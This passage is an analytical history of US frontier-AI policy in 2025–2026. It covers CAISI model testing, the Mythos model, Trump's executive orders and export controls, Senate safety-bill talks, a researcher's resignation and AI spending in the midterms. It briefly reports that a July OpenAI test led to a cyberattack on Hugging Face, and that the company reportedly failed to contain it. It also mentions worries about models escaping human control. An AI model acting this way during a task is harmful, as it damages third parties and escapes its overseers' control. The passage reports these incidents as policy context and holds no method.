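Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 but kept much of its work. CAISI still had to evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CAISI to run these evaluations with frontier developers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Trump administration therefore had a policy of testing models for dangerous capabilities nine months before Mythos.

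Safety groups welcomed the plan. Bullock (2025) singled out the section on evaluations for praise in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, IAPS, a think tank that works on risks from advanced AI, listed CAISI-led evaluations among the points that matched its own work. IAPS also mentioned discussing one of its ideas privately, but that idea was secure data centres, not evaluations. The praise is only weak evidence of influence, since groups also praise policies they had no part in writing.

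Companies had wanted the institute too. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the trade group ITI led more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, in asking Congress to give it a firm legal basis. The institute's survival probably did not depend on the advocates in that coalition.

Some advocates were preparing for political interest to return. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone advised colleagues after the Paris summit to draft rules that had no political chance yet, so that the drafts would be ready when an incident or a "stunning new capability" revived interest. Mythos was such a capability. Whittlestone's advice is close to Kingdon's advice to policy entrepreneurs.

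### Alarm over Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It worked with companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase to secure critical software through a programme called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). The company also briefed the American and British governments and published a 244-page report on the model, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

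Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the later executive order to Mythos. The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) adds that officials feared an AI-enabled cyberattack before the midterms. A *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* says the White House wanted to avoid the political consequences of such an attack, and that officials wanted to know whether the new models could be useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

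Anthropic had little political goodwill in Washington. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" that spring and effectively blacklisted it. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was soon almost as capable as Anthropic's model, which Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed in its own tests. Officials therefore did not have to rely on Anthropic for evidence of the danger.

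Anthropic affected the timing by publicising what Mythos could do instead of releasing it quietly. But OpenAI was so close behind that a quiet release would probably have delayed the alarm by only a few months.

In late April White House officials described their plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and on 4 May the press reported a possible order on reviewing models before release. Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said companies should release models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Nusca, 2026, *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar*). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

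### The calls that stopped the signing

Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, then cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand, while some of them were travelling to Washington. The draft would have let companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days early. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials had spent weeks negotiating the text, and that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the voluntary tests.

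Sacks had attended briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the order. He then called Trump to object. Politico reported that Sacks expected voluntary vetting to work like a licence and feared that a later administration could make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke with the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). But Musk denied stopping the order, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after it was stopped, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026).

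A source told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because Trump disliked regulation, and dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". No account of the drafting shows that safety groups wrote the order. The remark suggests that their reputation could hurt a proposal even when others wrote it.

Officials were also fighting over who should be in charge. Bessent thought that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead role in testing, but the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves.

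Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies had warned the administration that it could not put off an order forever. Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone, and Trump approved a 30-day window that evening. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

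Otherwise the text changed little. The calls delayed the order by 12 days and cut the review period by two-thirds. Sacks also worked to keep the tests voluntary while others wanted them compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

### The orders of 2023 and 2026 compared

The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with defending computer networks. Its third section covers frontier models, as section 4.2 of Biden's order did.

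| | Biden's order, section 4.2 | Trump's order, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory reports | Voluntary framework |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, until Commerce set other criteria | Those the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates after classified tests of hacking ability |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and the company's own test results | Access to the model itself |
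| Timing | Regular reports, including on planned training | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Dangers named | Biological weapons, software flaws, influence over events, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| Computing clusters | Owners report them | Nothing |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and a clause says the section does not authorise compulsory licensing |

The text counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", although many press reports described them as a period before public release. Release to partners may come weeks before public release, so officials could see a model well before the public does.

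Trump's order is weaker than Biden's in most respects because companies can choose not to take part. But companies that join Trump's framework give officials the model itself, rather than an account of their own tests, as under Biden's order. King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security* quotes a post in which the White House denied that this was oversight.

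CSIS doubts that the order will change companies' behaviour, because the leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order does "almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials would use such an open-ended order to gain more control over AI.

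### Where officials found the proposal

By May 2026, governments had been arranging with AI companies to test models before release for nearly three years. Sunak had announced early access to three companies' models in June 2023, the American companies had promised external testing that July, and the American institute had signed its first agreements in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* confirms that the new agreements built on those of 2024, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit Trump's priorities.

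Officials therefore had working examples both inside their own government and abroad. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) described the early plan as modelled on Britain's approach, in which it said officials make sure that models meet safety standards. That was imprecise, because Britain's institute cannot certify models. The final order is closer to the voluntary testing that the institute does.

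Other parts of the order have different origins. The classified tests with the NSA go back to Biden's instructions of October 2024. Releasing models to a few trusted partners first follows what Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the clause on licensing. The order contains neither safety advocates' compute threshold nor their concern about models escaping human control.

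Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cited one source as saying that Cairncross's office had started work on an AI security framework before Mythos. If so, not all the work on testing began because of Mythos. But that framework concerned models that federal, state and local governments would use, whereas the June order covers models that companies plan to release to anyone. The article also noted that Biden's order had already contained many of the ideas under discussion.

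Advocates have weaker links to government through staff than they did in 2023. MeriTalk's *Trump administration taps Chris Fall to lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director after realising he had worked at Anthropic. His replacement, Fall, was a science official in Trump's first term. Nobody has identified a network like Jason Matheny's at RAND that was involved in drafting the 2026 order.

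Advocates were also divided over the boldest version. In a Politico article, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, stressed the need to keep monitoring models after release. Helen Toner, who was running CSET, warned in the same article that barriers to release would keep powerful models inside companies for longer, hidden from independent experts. She preferred to give officials early access so they could advise companies, without a veto. The June order resembles that idea, but CAISI was already doing something similar, so the resemblance does not show that Toner influenced the order.

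Four kinds of document could settle how much the drafters borrowed:

- the first dated draft of the order, with the agencies' comments on it;
- the cyber director's framework as it stood before 7 April;
- the full testing agreements of 2024 and 2026;
- notes from the April meetings with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

If the first draft of the order copied language from the 2024 agreements, that would be strong evidence of continuity with the AI Safety Institute. A draft by the NSA or a company that included the 90-day window would instead support the view that events drove the policy. The evidence so far consists of a leaked draft from May, the signed order and accounts from mostly anonymous officials and executives. It fits the simple explanation that security officials alarmed by Mythos extended a testing programme they already had.

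Advocates still deserve some credit. People from the safety movement had helped make testing for dangerous capabilities a normal job for governments, above all in Britain. But even without them, NIST would probably have had a small testing unit, and the companies liked the voluntary arrangement. The security agencies would also have wanted access to a model that could break into most software.

### Republicans divided over AI

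More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter organised by the conservative group Humans First in the week of the planned signing. The letter urged Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. It came too late to have been the source of the draft, and it asked for more than the draft contained.

The day after the cancelled signing, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters. It found that 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security. The institute, an advocacy group, commissioned the poll, and few voters of any party would defend releasing a model that threatens national security. Still, Kahn cites many other polls in which most Republicans worry about AI's effects on jobs, education and children.

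The order's opponents had fewer voters behind them but better access. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* names officials at the National Economic Council and members of the vice president's staff as their allies. The council itself was split, since Hassett had made the comparison with drug approval and Baasch helped secure the clause disavowing it. Wiles rebuked Hassett and then rescued the order. The dispute was therefore partly among people who accepted that Mythos required some response but disagreed about how far to go.

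### Companies ask for formal rules

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on the voluntary framework, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with Bessent. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), the confrontation led to both models being taken down.

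Later that month officials pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. On 26 June they let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing a Politico report, says no American company had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

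AI executives had donated heavily to Trump, hoping he would leave them alone. Now some of them told Politico that his improvised controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said the industry was preparing "a coordinated push for an actual framework" and wanted it written into an executive order or a law.

The companies mainly wanted predictability. A written procedure with a deadline costs them less than a sudden ban, and they did not need safety groups to persuade them of that. They also feared that the administration would retaliate if they pressed too hard. Not all of them had changed their minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already backed the voluntary tests in May.

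Saif Khan, who had moved from CSET to the Biden administration, blamed the disorder on Trump's officials. He told Politico that because they had dismissed the risks, they had done "no preparatory work" and hired no experts. Khan had an interest in defending Biden's approach, and CAISI had been testing models all along. But Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, also thought the administration was probably overreacting to legitimate concerns.

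The June controls restricted frontier models far more than either president's order, yet no safety group is known to have proposed them. This complicates the idea that events make policy urgent and advocates make it strict. Alarmed and without an agreed plan, the government used powers it already had. Biden's last export rule was a partial precedent, since it would have covered model weights for some countries, but it did not restrict releases at home.

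### How much depended on advocates

Even without organised safety advocacy, the federal government would almost certainly (perhaps 90%) have responded to Mythos in some way by the end of June 2026. Treasury and the security agencies wanted a response, and officials feared being blamed for an attack. Advocates had failed to win back compulsory reporting in the fourteen months between the repeal and Mythos, but after Mythos the administration reversed part of its policy in eight weeks.

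The date would hardly have changed. CAISI's existing agreements may have saved officials a few weeks of designing a procedure, but the "doomer" label may have contributed to the 12 days they lost in May.

Advocates had more influence on the content, though much less than in 2023. Without them, there was still perhaps a 70% chance that the response would have included government access to models before release. They probably made that access more routine and better organised. The narrow focus on hacking, the choice of the NSA and the rejection of licensing came from other people. If safety groups had controlled the text, it would probably also have covered biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

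A president could revoke Trump's order in a day, as Trump revoked Biden's. Trump's order is better protected for now, because a Republican signed it and because the security agencies and the largest companies have reasons to keep it. Those reasons would exist even without advocates. Biden's 2023 order lacked that kind of support, and the work under it that best survived the repeal was testing that companies and security officials also found useful.

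## Incidents, a resignation and an election, July to December 2026

Trump's June order invited AI companies to let the government test new models but did not require them to. By early December, members of Congress had published three bills or draft bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and a White House body had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

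| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | An OpenAI test leads to a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face |
| August | The White House shows a few companies its voluntary framework for frontier models |
| 8 September | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 9 September | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules |
| 10 September | The press reports Senate talks on an AI safety bill |
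| 16 September | Twenty organisations write to the Senate's leaders |
| 29 September | The Senate talks stall; Trump signs an order on "super intelligence" |
| October | Trump's Super Intelligence Force holds its first meeting; Politico publishes a bill drafted by Anthropic |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| Early December | Stronger bills appear in Congress; the Force sets its deadline for auditors |

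### The July attack and the unpublished framework

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's release does, because it harmed an identifiable victim. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed licences for AI developers in 2023, sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the attack. LaCasse reports that Hawley called both OpenAI's test and the company's reported failure to limit the damage after discovering the attack "reckless".

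Trump had ordered the next policy step, the White House's voluntary framework, in June, before the attack, so the attack did not cause it. In August officials described the framework's outline to a handful of technology companies but published nothing. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right then asked the administration to release the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it. These groups probably had little direct influence on the text, since they were still trying to obtain it.

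### Was Coxon's resignation an event or advocacy?

On the evening of 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Hopkins (2026) reported in a personal newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, that the announcement had 104 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning.

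Coxon's resignation was sudden news to most of the public, but his reasons came from the arguments of the safety movement. He said he had resigned partly because the people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was attacking both of his employers, so this was not a company statement, and no account of the resignation suggests that a campaign group arranged it.

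Coxon would probably still have resigned without the campaigns of 2026, and newspapers would still have covered it, so by that test the resignation counts as an event. But if there had never been a safety movement, Anthropic might not have existed, let alone had a head of alignment research who could confirm the warning.

OpenAI responded quickly. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements, state laws that would strengthen the wider "safety ecosystem", standards agreed among the leading laboratories, and global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The company also emailed congressional offices to urge them to act. OpenAI had probably prepared these proposals before Coxon's post, but the post gave Congress more reason to read them.

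### Three weeks of Senate talks

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. According to LaCasse's summary of the report, people with knowledge of the talks said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive.

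The report appeared less than two days after Coxon's post. Three senators are unlikely to have started a bill and brought it close to introduction in that time, so the resignation more likely sped up existing work than started it. The July attack had also made a warning about losing control of AI easier to believe. In 2023 Senator Blumenthal had suggested that a similar warning from Altman might have been about unemployment. In September 2026 Thune, the Senate majority leader, spoke publicly about guardrails against AI's "more consequential threats".

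Rozen's Reuters report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), describes the negotiations. The commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that developers were meeting a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that the draft would also override state AI laws, which Rozen describes as state laws on certain risks from AI models.

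Cruz had championed the failed ban on state AI laws in 2025. The 2026 draft included some of the preemption he had wanted, in return for federal powers he had previously opposed. Coxon's resignation can help explain why he was negotiating that week, but the clause on state laws came from a much older dispute.

The talks soon lost momentum. On 14 September Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, saying the government already had adequate powers. The next day Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. By 16 September the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed to Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).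 Cruz said a committee could now take up the bill only after the election, in the last weeks of the old Congress.

An alarming event, a leading company's support and the Senate majority leader's interest were not enough to pass a law, or even to get this bill introduced before the election. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that defenders of existing policy usually win when the president is not pushing for change. The senators also had not agreed on a text, so Trump's opposition may not have been the only obstacle.

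### What the advocates asked for

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals sent a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored California's frontier bills. Groups from outside the safety movement also signed, such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The letter opened with "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and the accounts of whistleblowers.

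The letter cannot have been the source of the Senate draft, because Reuters had reported the draft's main features by 14 September. The signatories were at least partly trying to change the existing draft, especially its treatment of state laws.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential version of Anthropic's own AI safety bill. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, whose wording it called "not precise enough".

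The strongest text so far is a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by House members Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two other bills on 4 December.

| | Coalition letter, September | Senate draft, September | Anthropic's bill, October | SAFE AI Act draft, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Binding and set by government | A duty to take reasonable steps, not yet defined | Not reported | Set by government |
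| Outside checks | Compulsory independent audits | Government auditors could test products | Evaluators would need no licence | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Blocking a model | No specific demand | Under discussion, with a role for federal courts | Only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary could block a release |
| State laws | States may go further than federal law | Overrides some | Overrides some | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
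| Position in December | – | Stalled | Under revision | Published for discussion |

The senators were considering a power to block models, which the coalition's letter had not specifically requested. The clearest conflict was over state laws. The coalition wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, while the Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would both have overridden some state rules.

The other two bills in Congress are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which contains no binding federal safety standards. Under both, independent organisations would verify models and the government could block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues call it a "remarkable shift" that neither these bills nor the SAFE draft would override stronger state laws.

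The claim that the coalition's letter influenced the three December texts passes the hoop test, because the letter came first. But the midterms also took place between the letter and the texts, and state officials and child safety groups had successfully defended state laws in 2025. The licensing in the MONITOR Act resembles what Altman, Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed in 2023, so it need not have come from campaigners.

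A safety campaign is the more likely source of one part of the SAFE draft. That part would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources that go into building them. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. This is closer to the pause that the Future of Life Institute demanded in 2023 than anything in SB 1047 was. But companies had also begun to talk about slowing down. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months.

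### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House acted without Congress. According to its *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The administration also announced an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

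Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate among companies, consumers, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. At its first meeting, in October, the Force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It also told the official Emil Michael to set up ways to report incidents. By 4 December it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

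Trump's June order named only cyberattacks and did not mention the control of models. That concern appeared four months later, which could reflect the safety movement's influence. But an AI test had led to a real attack in the meantime, and officials could see without campaigners' help that control had failed.

The next table sets each step beside an earlier proposal from advocates.

| Policy step | Events before it | Older proposal |
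|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing framework, August | Mythos | RAND's Jeff Alstott recommended independent assessment of frontier models in 2023 |
| Senate draft, September | The July attack and Coxon's resignation | SB 1047 (2024) barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk |
| Work on incident reporting, October | The summer's incidents | SB 1047 required reports within 72 hours |
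| Deadline for auditors, December | The summer's incidents and the midterms | SB 1047 required outside auditors |
| Bills with a power to block models, December | The summer's incidents and the midterms | Alstott recommended a way to hold back unsafe models in 2023 |

Advocates had proposed something similar at least two years before each step, so the dates don't rule out their influence. The similarities are still weak evidence of it, because governments require audits and incident reports in many industries. OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois before the Force set its deadline. No public document shows that the Force's staff copied a safety group's wording.

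### Election spending

Both sides formed super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the midterms, including $27.9 million by industry groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million by groups that favour stronger rules (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

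| Network | Main supporters | General-election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, for light rules and a federal law that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First, for stronger safeguards | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | The four Democrats Gage names won; four of the five Republicans lost |
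| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, against candidates they linked to the AI industry | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All their targets lost |

Only part of the $44.4 million is safety advocacy. Anthropic's money is corporate political spending, and Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance focus more on who controls AI than on catastrophe. Brockman financed a campaign for light regulation while OpenAI was preparing to ask for mandatory rules. Hashim and Irwin report that he withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI staff protested.

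The election results are poor evidence that safety money changed votes, even though the industry appeared to lose badly. Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the national swing, in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's record supports that caution, because it backed candidates in both parties on the same issue, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost.

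If each of the four winning Democrats already had an 80% chance of winning (an invented figure) and the races were independent, all four would have won 41% of the time without any help. The perfect record claimed by Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, 11 defeats out of 11, is also slightly less impressive because it counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice. Both groups targeted him, so the list contains ten different candidates, nine of them Republicans.

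Industry's wins are no better evidence. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, which its candidates would nearly always have won anyway. In its biggest competitive race, it spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, backing Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost.

Winning a seat may not change policy either. In June Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's support, but he had written SB 1047 long before the group spent anything on him.

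Money could still influence legislators through fear, which a list of winners would not show. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that a group called Guardrails Action warned candidates in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. A politician who changed position to avoid an attack would not appear among the group's targets. Votes in the Congress that begins in January 2027 will be a better test, especially those of Republicans from safe seats who received no money from either side.

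### How data centres confuse the picture

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Residents of Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for federal office or governor. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had included tough positions on data centres in their platforms.

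Most of the opposition to data centres would probably have existed without the safety movement. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about Trump's data centre than about the cost of living. Opposing a data centre is also different from wanting tests for dangerous AI, and a local moratorium may stop construction without requiring anyone to examine a model.

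The polls disagree about how much AI mattered.

- In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage.
- Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also reports that most voters told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue.
- In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, only 1% said AI had driven their vote, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

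These figures are compatible if the pollsters asked different kinds of question. A voter can call several issues "major factors" but name only one as the main reason for a vote. NBC's figure also combines AI with data centres, so it cannot separate people who had Coxon's warning in mind from people worried about a data centre near their home. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a narrower and clearer finding, that big majorities opposed data centres in their own communities.

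The Cygnal poll also found that voters wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, drug companies and health insurers. Voters therefore seem to support AI regulation without choosing candidates because of it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek discussion that people were angry about a world "spinning faster" and beyond their control more than about any one thing. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School added that AI executives' warnings had increased public anxiety.

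Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans as strong supporters of AI. That proportion means little without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats. The two parties in Congress had similar average positions on AI safety and differed clearly only on data centres, so the Democratic victory is a better reason to expect restrictions on data centres than rules for frontier models.

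### 2023 and 2026 compared

Each of the three causes was stronger in 2026 than in 2023. The July test harmed another company, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed people without attacking anyone. Advocates had moved from open letters and expert advice to sponsoring state laws, building a broad coalition and supporting candidates. OpenAI and Anthropic were circulating policy proposals in Congress, where Altman had mainly testified in 2023. The opposition had grown too. Leading the Future started with about $100 million in August 2025, and far more lobbyists were working on AI than in 2023.

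The two years differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot establish how much each cause contributed. The events also strengthened the advocates, who cited the incidents in their letters and attracted donors afterwards. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future failed mainly because it did not foresee the incidents and the public reaction. Their explanation is plausible, but Democratic donors and AI company employees were already organising against the group.

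In spring 2023 advocates wrote both of the open letters that made extinction front-page news. In 2026 the most alarming news came from a company's failed test and from a researcher who resigned, so public fear depended less on campaigns. Advocates had been campaigning all year, but reports of a Senate bill appeared in September, within two days of Coxon's post, which also suggests that campaigns mattered less.

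The sources of policy ideas are harder to separate. By 2026, senators could find requirements for audits, incident reports and safety plans in state laws that advocates had helped write. Those laws would have stayed in place even if every safety group had closed that January.

Events had grown larger and advocacy stronger, but there was still no federal law by early December. Biden had wanted to act in 2023 and required reports by executive order, whereas Trump opposed new legislation in 2026. The difference between the two presidents may explain more about federal policy than the growth in events or advocacy.

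Without organised safety advocacy in 2026, there was perhaps an 85% chance that Senate leaders would still have negotiated over an AI safety bill that autumn, at about the same time, because the July attack, the resignation and OpenAI's request would still have happened. The content of the bills would have changed more. There was perhaps a 60% chance that the strongest bill in December would have protected stricter state laws, which had other defenders, and a 25% chance that it would have limited the growth of AI capabilities. For now, how long any of this lasts depends on Trump, who created the Super Intelligence Force without Congress and could close it the same way.
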